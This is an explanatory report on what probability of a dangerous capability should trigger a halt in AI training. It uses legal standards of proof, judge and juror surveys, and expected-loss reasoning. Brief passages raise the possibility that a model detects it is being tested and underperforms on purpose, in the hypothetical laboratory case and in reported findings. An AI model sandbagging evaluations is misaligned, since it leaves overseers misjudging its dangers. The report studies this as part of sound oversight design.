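# Choosing a standard of proof for halting AI training from the costs of false halts and missed crossings

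## The dispute over a halt and its two possible errors

A standard of proof is the amount of support a claim needs before a decision-maker acts on it. Criminal courts require more support than civil courts, largely because most legal systems regard a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal. AI governance raises a similar choice. A company's safety policy or an agreement between states may require a developer to stop training an AI model once it gains a dangerous ability, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. If experts disagree about whether the model has that ability, someone has to decide how probable it must be before training stops. A very demanding standard may allow a dangerous model to become more dangerous as training continues, while the developer may lose months of useful work if the standard is very lax.

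Governments face a general form of this problem, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. A standard of proof for halts is a partial answer, with the advantage that the parties can agree on it before a dispute over a particular model begins.

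### Training, testing and the rule that stops training

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Each is a neural network with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts those weights until the model performs well. Bengio and colleagues describe two main stages. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and alternate between refining and testing until they are satisfied.

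A halt is an order to stop training. The weights stay on the developer's computers as they were when training stopped, so training can later resume from the same point, and the model keeps the abilities it already has.

Developers and outside testers run capability evaluations to find out what a model can do. Some are written exams, while others give a long practical task to the model or to people working with its help. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, that requires a halt or stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. A crossing occurs when a model reaches the threshold, whether or not anyone has shown that it did. Evaluations provide evidence about whether a crossing has occurred, but that evidence can be misleading.

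Capability thresholds and conditions for halting development are already common in AI companies' safety policies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found thresholds in nine and halting conditions in eight. The companies generally promise to halt only if a model gains the dangerous ability before adequate safeguards are in place. The question of proof is easier to see under a simpler rule, in which crossing the threshold is enough to stop training.

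One reason experts might disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold is the threshold's wording. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes current threshold definitions as largely qualitative. For example, OpenAI's biological threshold, which METR reprints, depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance". Two experts can accept every test result and still disagree about what is meaningful. Some treaty proposals avoid this problem by setting the threshold at an amount of computation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, mentions one that would prohibit training above 2.5 × 10^25 operations (individual arithmetical steps). An inspector can in principle count operations, but the count is only a rough guide to the finished model's abilities, which are what worry the drafters.

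The other reason is that test results can be inconclusive or misleading. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological abilities, developers state which scores would "rule in" a capability and which would "rule out" one. A model that fails a very easy test is probably weak, but a score between the two marks leaves the matter open. A harder test may not settle it either. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run and use for a decision. He concedes that a model might do well on them and still lack the dangerous capability, because succeeding in a controlled setting is not the same as causing harm in the world. He advises assuming a strong possibility of the capability at that point and acting on it, which is already a view about the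 standard of proof. Bengio and colleagues report the opposite risk, that a dangerous ability could go undetected because models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. They also report that results depend heavily on the examples and prompts that testers choose.

### A hypothetical laboratory

Several authors have suggested moving the most advanced AI training into one international institution. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes giving a single body the sole right to train models above a set amount of computing power. No such body exists, and the following case, including all its numbers, is hypothetical.

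A dozen governments have founded a joint international laboratory. Its charter requires it to halt training of a model once the model can guide a person without scientific training through both producing and releasing a biological weapon capable of mass casualties. A panel of nine experts decides whether this has happened. The arrangement draws partly on Hastings-Woodhouse (2025). *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes halting thresholds and a board of technical experts for a project that the US government would run alone.

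Midway through post-training of the laboratory's newest model, the evaluators report two results. On written questions about laboratory work, the model outscores most of the specialists who took the same test. In a practical trial, forty volunteers without scientific training attempt a harmless procedure that biologists consider about as hard as the dangerous one. Seven of the twenty who have the model's help succeed, compared with two of the twenty who have only the internet.

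Some members of the panel think that a success rate of seven in twenty is enough to show that the model has crossed the threshold, since a group bent on mass murder needs to succeed only once. Others argue that the volunteers worked in a well-stocked laboratory with nobody to hide from, and that the trial did not test release, which the charter also requires. One member worries that the trial understated the model's abilities, because the model may have detected the test and underperformed. The chair asks each of the nine members for the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Their answers range from 30% to 85% and average 60%.

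All nine are being reasonable, and they may still disagree after more argument. Meanwhile, the training run is continuing, and the laboratory needs a decision.

### Four outcomes

A power to stop a system can fail because no one uses it when it is needed or because someone uses it without cause. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how institutions interrupt dangerous systems, Perez (2026) uses the red button beside an escalator as the simplest case. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. But pressing the button without cause can also injure people, because the steps stop suddenly under everyone standing on them.

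Anyone who looks can see the hazard at the escalator, but the laboratory's panel cannot see a crossing directly, so it may make either error in good faith. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether a crossing has occurred and whether training halts.

| | A crossing has occurred | No crossing has occurred |
|---|---|---|
| **Training halts** | Correct halt | False halt (extra loss F) |
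| **Training continues** | Missed crossing (extra loss M) | Correct continuation |

A false halt means stopping training when no crossing has occurred. F is the extra loss this causes compared with continuing. It comes from idle chips and staff, a delay in whatever good the model would have done, and perhaps ground lost to a rival outside the agreement. A missed crossing means letting training continue after a crossing has occurred. M is the extra loss this causes compared with halting. It comes from whatever further training adds to the danger, such as a more capable model for thieves to steal or insiders to misuse.

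Both definitions include the word "extra" because even correct decisions can involve losses. A correct halt idles the chips just as a false one does, and it leaves a dangerous set of weights in existence that somebody might steal during the halt. M excludes the loss from such a theft because it includes only the part of the danger that halting would have prevented. Similarly, ordinary accidents may still happen if the model has not crossed and training continues, so F is measured against an outcome that may include accidents.

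The table also sorts outcomes by the facts, not by how well the panel reasoned, so a panel that weighs the evidence well can still order a false halt. A missed crossing can turn out to be harmless if no one ever misuses the model. M must therefore be an average over the possible consequences of a missed crossing, most of which may be harmless and a few terrible.

### Threshold, standard and burden

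Real disputes tend to combine several questions. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. This halted use rather than training, but the argument resembled one over a training halt. As Perez recounts it, the government pointed to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards and disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. No law had specified beforehand what had to be proved, to what standard, or whether the government bore the burden of proof.

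The capability threshold sets what someone has to show, and the standard of proof sets how firmly they have to show it. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the standard is not met.

Suppose the laboratory's charter requires a halt when a crossing is more likely than not. The panel estimates a 60% probability of a crossing, so training halts. If the charter instead requires "clear and convincing evidence", a legal standard that judges in surveys have put at roughly 75%, training continues, even though the model, the volunteers and the nine experts are the same.

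If a cautious laboratory lowered the threshold instead, say to the ability to guide someone with a biology degree, training would halt even when everyone was certain that the model could not help an untrained person. A lower standard of proof halts training only when the evidence leaves enough doubt about that. For a related reason, Hastings-Woodhouse keeps two thresholds, with staff required to report capabilities well below the level at which the project must pause, so that the leadership learns of them early without having to stop training then.

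The burden of proof can also reverse the result. The charter in the example uses proof of crossing, under which training continues unless someone shows to the required standard that the model has crossed. It could instead use proof of no crossing, under which training halts unless someone shows to that standard that the model has not crossed. Suppose the standard is still 75% and the panel still puts the probability of a crossing at 60%. Training continues under proof of crossing, because 60% is below 75%. It halts under proof of no crossing, because the probability that the model has not crossed is 40%, which is also below 75%.

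Hastings-Woodhouse places the burden of proof on those who want to continue. At set checkpoints, technical teams would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that proceeding is safe, and the board could approve it only by a supermajority. A safety case is broader than proof of no crossing because it could also rest on good safeguards, but under either requirement, work could not proceed if the evidence were missing or inconclusive. OpenAI (2026), in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, gave this kind of reason for pausing some work on its model Astra in August, saying it could not rule out a crossing. The supermajority rule sets how many board members must be persuaded, which is separate from the standard of proof, or how sure each of them must be.

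For a single decision, the standard and the burden of proof together amount to one threshold, the lowest probability of a crossing at which training stops. If the side seeking a halt must prove a crossing to 75%, training stops at a probability of 75%. If the side seeking to continue must prove to 75% that there is no crossing, training stops once the probability of a crossing exceeds 25%. Under a "more likely than not" standard, the burden matters only when the probability is exactly 50%.

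### Degrees of belief and expected loss

A 60% probability that the model has crossed describes the panel's confidence, given what it knows, since the model either has crossed or has not. Someone with that confidence should consider a crossing about as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 60 red balls and 40 white ones. New test results can change the figure even if the model has not changed. Two experts can also assign different probabilities after seeing the same results, for instance because one was more suspicious of the model to begin with.

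Such figures can be roughly checked over time. If a panel gives a 60% probability of a crossing in many disputes that are later resolved, about 60% of them should turn out to involve crossings. Nobody has a long record of this kind for dangerous AI capabilities, which is a reason to treat the panel's average as a working estimate rather than a measurement. The average also hides how much the experts disagree. Nine experts whose answers ranged from 30% to 85% could have the same average as nine who all answered 60%, though the first panel would have more to gain from further discussion.

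The expected loss of an action is the average of its possible losses, each weighted by its probability. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that F, the cost of a false halt, is $10 billion and M, the cost of a missed crossing, is $40 billion. Both correct outcomes count as zero, since F and M already measure the extra loss from acting wrongly. For someone who puts the probability of a crossing at 60%, halting has a 40% chance of being a false halt, so its expected loss is 0.4 × $10 billion, or $4 billion. Continuing has a 60% chance of being a missed crossing, so its expected loss is 0.6 × $40 billion, or $24 billion. These figures are averages for ranking the two actions before anyone knows the truth, not forecasts of the actual loss, and here halting has a much lower expected loss.

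If the two costs are swapped, so that a false halt loses $40 billion and a missed crossing $10 billion, the expected loss is $16 billion from halting and $6 billion from continuing. The panel's belief is still 60%. A laboratory required to halt whenever a crossing is more likely than not would therefore halt in both cases, even though halting has the larger expected loss in the second.

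## Legal standards of proof expressed as probabilities

Courts use a handful of standards of proof, such as "more likely than not," and anyone drafting a charter for halting AI training would probably borrow from these. None of them has an official probability, so researchers have asked judges to assign one to each. The judges agree closely on some standards and hardly at all on others.

### The phrases and their uses

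American courts use three standards for the final decision in a trial. In *Procedure's Magical Number Three*, Clermont (1987) translates them roughly as more likely than not, much more likely than not, and virtually certain.

Preponderance of the evidence is the usual standard in civil cases, such as a claim for damages after a car accident. The side with the burden of proof wins if its claim is more likely true than false. English courts call this standard the balance of probabilities. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard for civil matters in which a mistake would do unusual harm. Courts require it in many fraud cases, before ending a parent's rights over a child, and before committing someone to a psychiatric hospital. Proof beyond a reasonable doubt is the standard for a criminal conviction. Judges in the District of Columbia tell jurors that they have a reasonable doubt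 if they are not "firmly convinced" of the defendant's guilt.

Two lower standards govern what the police may do before a trial. An officer with specific grounds for reasonable suspicion may briefly stop a person and pat them down for weapons. An arrest or a search requires probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime or that evidence of one will turn up. Despite its name, probable cause does not require guilt to be more likely than not. These standards permit early steps that a court can later review. In that respect, a stop or an arrest is more like a halt than a conviction is, since training can resume after a halt.

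Judges openly base the standard of proof on how harmful a mistake would be. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the US Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence before a state could end parental rights, while the dissenting justices would have accepted a preponderance. McCauliff (1982) observes in *Burdens of Proof* that both sides agreed the standard expresses how much risk of error is acceptable, but disagreed about the interests at stake. In theory a court could set the standard anywhere on a continuous scale to suit those interests. Clermont suggests that the law settled on three levels because people cannot distinguish much finer degrees of certainty.

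### How judges translate the phrases

*Legal Standards By The Numbers* (Seltzer and colleagues, 2016) reports the survey that covers this list most fully. Between December 2007 and April 2012, 124 judges at training conferences, nearly all from state trial courts, translated six phrases into percentages on a questionnaire, in steps of five points. Almost everyone who received the form completed it, so the survey avoids the low response that is the main weakness of postal surveys. However, judges who attend conferences may differ from those who stay away.

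Two older surveys of judges allow a comparison. McCauliff wrote to every federal judge in 1981 and received 195 completed forms. For *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, Simon and Mahan (1971) surveyed 1,200 state and federal judges by mail, and about a third responded. They answered on a scale of ten, which the table converts to percentages. The figures in brackets are standard deviations in percentage points, which measure how widely the answers spread around the average.

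| Standard | Seltzer and colleagues | McCauliff | Simon and Mahan (judges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 42.1% (22.5) | 29.6% | not asked |
| Probable cause | 49.7% (16.6) | 44.5% | not asked |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 54.4% (5.4) | 55.3% | 61% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 73.4% (10.6) | 75.0% | not asked |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90.1% (7.0) | 90.3% | 89% |

Judges' average figure for reasonable doubt stayed close to 90% over about forty years, but individual judges differed more. Of the 171 who gave McCauliff a figure for reasonable doubt, 21 wrote 100%. Judge Jack Weinstein, who sat on a federal court in New York, had already pointed out that a standard of 100% would mean acquitting every guilty defendant.

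The averages for preponderance are above 50% partly because of how the answer forms were designed. Simon and Mahan's scale went up in half points, so a judge who meant "just over half" had to mark 5.5, and more than half of the judges chose that answer. A minority gave much higher answers, which raised the average to 6.1. Seltzer and colleagues used steps of five percentage points, which probably had a similar effect because 55% was the lowest answer above 50%.

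Judges agree much less about the two standards for police action, reasonable suspicion and probable cause. Their answers for reasonable suspicion averaged 42.1% with a standard deviation of 22.5 points, so neither 20% nor 65% was an unusual answer. Seltzer and colleagues conclude that the same stop or search could be lawful before one judge and unlawful before another. The judges also gave probable cause almost the same figure as preponderance, although probable cause is clearly the weaker standard in law.

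### How jurors read them

People without legal training interpret the phrases differently again. Simon and Mahan questioned 69 people on jury duty in an Illinois county after they had heard a recorded homicide trial and deliberated on it. On average, they required a 79% probability of guilt to convict, but eleven would have convicted at 50% or less, while 25 required 100%. Their average for preponderance, the civil standard, was 77%, so on average they hardly distinguished it from the criminal standard.

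Judges in England and Wales now tell jurors to convict only if they are "sure". McKeown, Keane and Stares (2025), in *Comprehension of "sure" as the description of the criminal standard of proof*, asked 1,152 people eligible for jury service about this wording. *How sure is 'sure' enough?* (New Law Journal, 2026) reports that 76% believed they had to be "absolutely certain", while 10% thought "probable" was enough. About half thought any doubt at all required an acquittal. In an older study, summarised in *How sure is 'sure'?* (New Law Journal, 2026), the legal scholar Michael Zander asked for numbers and found that around half the public wanted 100% certainty.

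An AI laboratory's panel would consist of experts, who may be more consistent than jurors, but a charter that asked them to be "sure" of a crossing would still be risky. Panel members who took "sure" to mean absolutely certain, as most of the English respondents did, would never vote to halt, because no evaluation can provide that certainty.

### Words, numbers and verdicts

In 1985, Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton tested whether different definitions of the standard of proof changed mock jurors' verdicts. According to Seltzer and colleagues, changing the legal wording made no difference, but when the definitions gave the standard as 51%, 71% or 91%, the mock jurors found for the defendant more often as the figure rose. Kagehiro's 1990 review of the research, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, reported that legal wording with a number attached also worked as intended.

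Other experiments show that wording alone can change verdicts, though not always as its drafters intend. In 1976 Norbert Kerr and colleagues gave 645 students varying definitions of reasonable doubt, and those told that essentially any doubt counted as reasonable were the least likely to convict. Colorado revised its model instruction in 2022 to refer to a "real possibility" that the defendant is not guilty. *The effect of jury instructions on verdict thresholds and guilt perception* describes a mock-jury experiment with 896 people, in which the "real possibility" sentence made participants more confident of guilt than an otherwise identical instruction without it. More than a third read the sentence as placing some of the burden of proof on the defence.

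If a charter states its standard of proof only in words, the decision to halt training can also depend on who sits on the panel, even when everyone agrees on the probability of a crossing. Suppose the charter requires "clear and convincing evidence" and the panel puts that probability at 65%. In 1978, Judge Weinstein surveyed the ten judges of his district about the phrase, and McCauliff reprints their answers. Going by those answers, three of the judges would halt training at 65% and four would let it continue. Of the other three, one gave a range from 60% to 70%, one called the standard elusive and unhelpful, and one could not give a number.

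Writing "75%" into the charter removes that disagreement. The number should appear beside the phrase every time the phrase is used, because readers tend to ignore definitions kept elsewhere. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reserves "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but when David Budescu and colleagues asked 556 people what the phrase meant in statements about the climate, typical answers fell between 65% and 75%. Seltzer and colleagues report that Budescu's group found people understood such statements best when they saw the words and the number together.

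Courts have mostly refused to use numbers. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) describes *McCullough v. State* (1983), a Nevada case in which the trial judge told the jury that reasonable doubt was about seven and a half on a scale of ten. The state's supreme court reversed the decision, calling reasonable doubt "inherently qualitative" and warning that a number might lower the prosecution's burden. That was a fair worry about 75%, since most judges in the surveys would have named a higher figure. The ruling is a weaker argument against numbers in a charter, because the drafters can choose the figure they want and the panel already gives its opinions as percentages.

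Asking for a probability could also affect the decision. Among Simon and Mahan's jurors, 51% of those who gave a verdict straight away said "guilty", compared with 38% of those who had to estimate the probability first. Chance could explain the gap, because the groups had only 37 and 32 members, but two groups of students differed in the same direction. If the effect is real, a panel that has to state a probability before voting might be somewhat less likely to vote to halt.

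### Three working values

This report treats preponderance of the evidence as a probability of 50%, clear and convincing evidence as 75%, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt as 90%. These are the probabilities of a crossing at which training stops if the side seeking a halt has the burden of proof. The thresholds become 50%, 25% and 10% if the burden is on the side seeking to continue.

The three values are conventions. No court has adopted them, and a different group of judges would have produced slightly different averages. The figure for preponderance follows the legal definition, which any probability above one half satisfies, rather than the survey averages of 54% to 61%. The other two are rounded survey averages. For clear and convincing evidence, 70% would have been nearly as defensible as 75%.

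This report assigns no working value to probable cause or reasonable suspicion because judges disagree too much about them. As a rough guide where they matter, the survey averages are 45% to 50% for probable cause and 30% to 42% for reasonable suspicion. Even the weakest standard on the list therefore means a probability of about 30% or more. A laboratory that wanted to halt training at a 5% or 10% probability of a crossing would have no familiar legal standard to use, unless it moved the burden of proof to those who want to continue.

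### Objections to treating proof as probability

Some legal scholars deny that a standard of proof is a probability. Most of their arguments concern trials, which end by holding someone responsible. Several of these arguments are weaker when applied to halting AI training, because a halt doesn't involve blaming anyone.

*Trial by Mathematics* (Tribe, 1971) is the classic attack on using numerical probabilities at trial. One of its main examples is *People v. Collins*, a California robbery case in which witnesses described a woman with a blond ponytail and a bearded Black man in a yellow car. The police arrested a couple who roughly matched. The prosecutor assigned a probability to each of six characteristics, multiplied them, and told the jury that the chance of the couple's innocence was one in twelve million. The jury convicted, but the California Supreme Court reversed in 1968, for reasons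 that Tribe endorses. The prosecutor had no data for the six probabilities and multiplied them as if they were independent, although men with beards often have moustaches too. He ignored the chance that the witnesses were wrong or the robbers disguised. He also confused how rare the description was with how likely a matching couple was to be innocent. If one couple in twelve million fit the description, one would expect about two matches among 24 million couples, and the chance that a matching couple was innocent would be roughly one in two.

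A defender of probability can answer that these were mathematical mistakes, which the court exposed with better mathematics. Tribe anticipates this reply and argues that the harm from misuse counts against a method that invites it, and that jurors are poorly placed to challenge calculations they cannot follow. The same worry applies outside trials. The laboratory's panel has one clear result, from the volunteer trial, and a vague suspicion that the model underperformed on purpose. The panel could easily base its estimate on the clear result and forget the suspicion because nobody can measure it. Experts are less likely than jurors to be overawed by arithmetic, but they can still mistakenly multiply figures from two tests that share the same flaw.

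According to McCauliff, Tribe's other main concern was that telling jurors how much risk of convicting an innocent person they may accept would damage the symbolic role of the reasonable doubt standard, and might lead them to apply a weaker one. A court that announces it will convict at 90% tells each defendant that it tolerates one wrongful conviction in ten among cases at that threshold. I think this objection has little force for training halts, because a laboratory that announces it will halt at 75% admits only that some halts will be unnecessary, which may annoy its engineers but does not condemn any of them.

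### The blue bus

A different argument relies on cases in which the probability is high but the proof still seems inadequate. Philosophers call these cases proof paradoxes, and Ross (2024) discusses them in an introduction to the philosophy of legal proof. The best known is the blue bus problem. *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof* (2015) uses it to examine the whole debate, while conceding that the problem is too simple to be realistic.

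In one version, a bus forces a driver off the road at night, and the driver sees only that it was a bus. The Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses on that road, and the Red Bus Company runs the other 20%. Without other evidence, the probability that a blue bus was responsible is 80%. That is well above 50%, so the Blue Bus Company has to pay on a purely probabilistic reading of the preponderance standard, a result many people find unacceptable.

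Suppose instead that the two companies run equal numbers of buses. A witness says the bus was blue, and tests show that this witness identifies colours correctly 80% of the time in similar light. The probability is again 80%, but now most people would let the driver win. If 80% is enough with the witness but not with the fleet figures, proof seems to require something besides probability.

One reply is that the probability in the first case is lower than it looks, because a driver who offers the court only fleet sizes may not have looked for better evidence, or may have found some and withheld it. Another reply is to add a second measure. Clermont describes Neil Cohen's proposal to judge a fact-finder's sureness by both the estimated probability and the level of confidence in that estimate, so a high estimate based on very little evidence could still fall short.

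Neither reply fully explains the unease, which I think comes largely from how fleet figures would distribute liability. Over a hundred such accidents, the Blue Bus Company would pay for all of them, although its buses caused about eighty, and could not reduce its payments by driving more carefully. The Red Bus Company would never pay, however carelessly its drivers drove. With witnesses, each company would pay for about half the accidents, and each would sometimes pay for accidents the other caused.

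The equivalent for a halt would be a laboratory that has not tested its new model but knows that four in five earlier models of the same size crossed the threshold. Stopping on that basis seems much less troubling than making the bus company pay, because people routinely take precautions based on general statistics. The proposed treaty limits on training computation would also rely on such statistics. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) contrasts a verdict with a bet, which a person may base on any available information, and a halt is closer to a bet in this respect. The panel can also order tests while training is stopped and replace the general figure with evidence about the model itself.

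Some of the problem remains, because a developer whose training runs are always halted for their size has little reason to make its models safer, just as the Blue Bus Company has little reason to drive carefully. The objection also still applies to preventive measures against people. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which deals with predictions of violence, cites work by Sandra Mayson showing that American law has never settled what probability of future crime justifies detaining someone before trial. Locking people up because of what similar people have done is hard to defend even if nobody calls it punishment, but halting a training run takes away nobody's liberty.

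### Relative plausibility

Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo's relative plausibility theory holds that jurors compare the two sides' explanations rather than calculate how probable a claim is. Jurors ask whether one explanation is sufficiently better, considering how much of the evidence it covers, how coherent it is and how many unlikely assumptions it needs. Allen and Pardo object that the numbers in a probabilistic account are "literally just made up by the decision maker". Lazic (2026) sets out this and their other objections to probability in *Relative plausibility versus probabilism*, a reply to the theory.

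Lazic answers that the two accounts operate at different levels, with relative plausibility describing the task and probability theory describing one way to carry it out. Judgments of plausibility follow the rules of probability if they meet a few consistency conditions, such as not depending on the order in which someone considers the evidence. The relative plausibility of two explanations then becomes their odds, which is the probability of one divided by the probability of the other. Lazic adds that declining to give numbers leaves part of the method unspecified and does not solve the problem of where the numbers come from. That seems right to me, though it does not make invented numbers any better. The complaint about invented numbers applies fully to a decision to halt training, because such estimates have no track record.

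Comparing explanations has another defect as a guide to deciding on a halt. Suppose the panel gives a 40% probability to the explanation that the model has crossed the threshold, 35% to the explanation that the volunteers succeeded because their laboratory was so well equipped, and 25% to luck. The model has not crossed in either of the last two cases, so the probability of no crossing is 60%, even though a crossing is the best single explanation. The panel needs the total probability of each outcome because the losses from a false halt or a missed crossing depend on whether the model has crossed, not on which explanation is most probable.

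Allen and Pardo also point to the conjunction paradox, which arises when a claim has several parts. The threshold in the laboratory's charter has two parts, producing a weapon and releasing it. Suppose the panel gives each ability a 70% probability and treats the two as independent. Each part meets a 50% standard, but the probability of both is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, which falls short.

Lazic gives two replies. The first is that the law requires only that each part meet the standard, so there is no need to multiply. The second is to multiply the odds instead of the probabilities, which gives (0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3), or about 5.4 to 1 in favour of the claim. But that is the ratio of the probability that the model has both abilities (49%) to the probability that it has neither (9%). It omits the 42% probability that the model has only one, which does not count as a crossing under the charter. The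 odds of a crossing are therefore 49 to 51.

The charter should apply the standard to the probability that a model has both abilities. If it instead followed the legal approach and required a halt once each ability separately met the standard, training would sometimes stop when a crossing was unlikely. The panel should estimate the combined probability directly, without assuming independence, since a model that can guide someone through production may well be able to help with release too. If the probability of each ability is 70%, the probability of both could be anything from 40% to 70%.

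## How the costs of the two errors set the probability at which to halt

In the laboratory example, the probability of a crossing was 60%. Halting had the lower expected loss when a false halt cost $10 billion and a missed crossing cost $40 billion, but continuing had the lower expected loss when the costs were swapped. For each pair of costs, halting and continuing have the same expected loss at one probability, called the halt probability, p*. Drafters who want to minimise expected loss should make p* the standard for stopping training.

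### The derivation

Let p be the probability of a crossing. Continuing causes an extra loss only if the model has crossed, so its expected loss is pM. Halting causes one only if the model has not crossed, which has probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)F. Halting is therefore no worse than continuing when

(1 − p)F ≤ pM.

Multiplying out the left side gives F − pF ≤ pM. Adding pF to both sides gives F ≤ pF + pM, which is the same as F ≤ p(F + M). Dividing by F + M leaves

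p ≥ F/(F + M),

and the right-hand side is p*. With F at $10 billion and M at $40 billion, p* is 10/50, or 20%. With the costs swapped it is 80%. The panel's 60% lies between the two, which is why the better choice changed.

The expected loss from continuing exceeds the expected loss from halting by (F + M)(p − p*). With the original costs, continuing at a 60% probability adds $50 billion × 0.4, or $20 billion, to the expected loss, while continuing at 22% adds only $1 billion. So if a panel can't decide whether the probability is just above or just below the standard, the two choices have nearly the same expected loss.

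Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by F turns it into p* = 1/(1 + M/F), so p* depends only on the ratio of the costs.

| M/F | Relative cost of the errors | p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1/99 | A false halt costs 99 times as much as a missed crossing | 99% |
| 1/9 | A false halt costs 9 times as much | 90% |
| 1 | The two errors cost the same | 50% |
| 9 | A missed crossing costs 9 times as much as a false halt | 10% |
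| 99 | A missed crossing costs 99 times as much | 1% |
| 999 | A missed crossing costs 999 times as much | 0.1% |

Doubling the costs of both errors doesn't change p*, the probability at which to halt. High stakes alone are therefore not a reason for a strict or lax standard. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) makes this point about criminal trials. A more serious charge makes it worse to convict an innocent person and also worse to release a guilty one.

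*Decision theory* (Taroni, Bozza and Biedermann, 2020) presents the rule to forensic scientists in the form of odds, which is sometimes easier to use. Halting is no worse than continuing when the odds of a crossing, p/(1 − p), are at least F/M. If a missed crossing costs four times as much as a false halt, odds of one to four are enough to halt.

### Kaplan, Cullison and Blackstone's ratio

The rule comes from the study of criminal trials. According to Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, the legal scholars John Kaplan and Alan Cullison arrived at it independently, in 1968 and 1969. In Kaplan's version, as Koppl (2018) describes it in *Comment on Laudan*, the jury should convict if the expected cost of an acquittal is greater than its expected benefit. The expected cost is the probability of guilt multiplied by the harm of acquitting a guilty person,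 and the expected benefit is the probability of innocence multiplied by the harm of convicting an innocent person. When the decision is whether to halt AI training, a false conviction corresponds to a false halt and a false acquittal to a missed crossing.

Within two years, Justice Harlan of the US Supreme Court cited Kaplan in *In re Winship* (1970), arguing that the reasonable doubt standard reflects how much worse a false conviction is than a false acquittal. Harlan gave no figure, and the Court has never adopted one.

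Scholars who wanted a figure usually took it from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that punishing one innocent person is worse than letting ten guilty people go free. If that means a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the standard for conviction is 10/(10 + 1), or about 91%. Jellema quotes Voltaire, who preferred acquitting two guilty people to convicting one innocent person, and Benjamin Franklin, who put the number at a hundred. The same formula gives standards of 67% and 99% for these ratios.

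These ratios have little authority outside their own time. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (Epps, 2015) traces the prominence of Blackstone's principle largely to an age when death was the only penalty for many crimes, and finds no compelling justification for it today. Many Americans do not seem to share the principle. *Aversion to Error* (Bastian) reports research in which they rated wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions as equally bad, which would imply a standard of 50%. For a training halt, the ratio may well be reversed, with a missed crossing worse than a false halt. If a missed crossing is ten times as costly, p* is 1/11, or about 9%.

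### Why correct outcomes matter

The 91% figure takes account of only two of the four possible outcomes of a trial. It compares how bad the two errors are and leaves out how good or bad the correct verdicts are. The complete formula covers all four:

p* = (U_TN − U_FP) / [(U_TN − U_FP) + (U_TP − U_FN)].

Each U is a utility, a number that expresses how desirable an outcome is. "Positive" means a decision to convict or to halt, and "negative" means a decision not to. The last column gives the values that the legal scholar Erik Lillquist suggested for a criminal trial.

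| Symbol | Criminal trial | AI training | Lillquist's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| U_TP (true positive) | Conviction of a guilty person | Correct halt | 1 |
| U_FP (false positive) | Conviction of an innocent person | False halt | −10 |
| U_TN (true negative) | Acquittal of an innocent person | Correct continuation | 0 |
| U_FN (false negative) | Acquittal of a guilty person | Missed crossing | −1 |

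Lillquist gave acquitting an innocent person a value of 0 and convicting a guilty one, the best outcome, a value of 1. He gave a false acquittal a value of −1 because it forgoes that benefit, and a false conviction a value of −10, making it ten times as bad. If the defendant is innocent, acquitting is better than convicting by 0 − (−10), or 10. If the defendant is guilty, convicting is better than acquitting by 1 − (−1), or 2. The standard is therefore 10/(10 + 2), or 83%, although the ratio between the two errors is still Blackstone's ten to one.

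Assigning other plausible values to correct verdicts moves the standard much further. *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof* (Laudan and Saunders, 2009) collected proposals that all made a false conviction ten times as bad as a false acquittal. According to Jellema, the resulting standards ranged from 55% to 95%.

The ratio between the utilities of the two errors is unreliable because utility has no natural zero. Subtracting 10 from each of Lillquist's values does not change which outcomes he prefers or how strongly. But a false conviction now scores −20 and a false acquittal −11, so the false conviction looks less than twice as bad, and the formula that uses errors alone would give 65%. The formula with four outcomes still gives 83%, because the differences are still 10 and 2. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*,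 compares utility to temperature. The ratio between two temperatures changes when they are converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but a rise of twenty degrees is twice a rise of ten on either scale.

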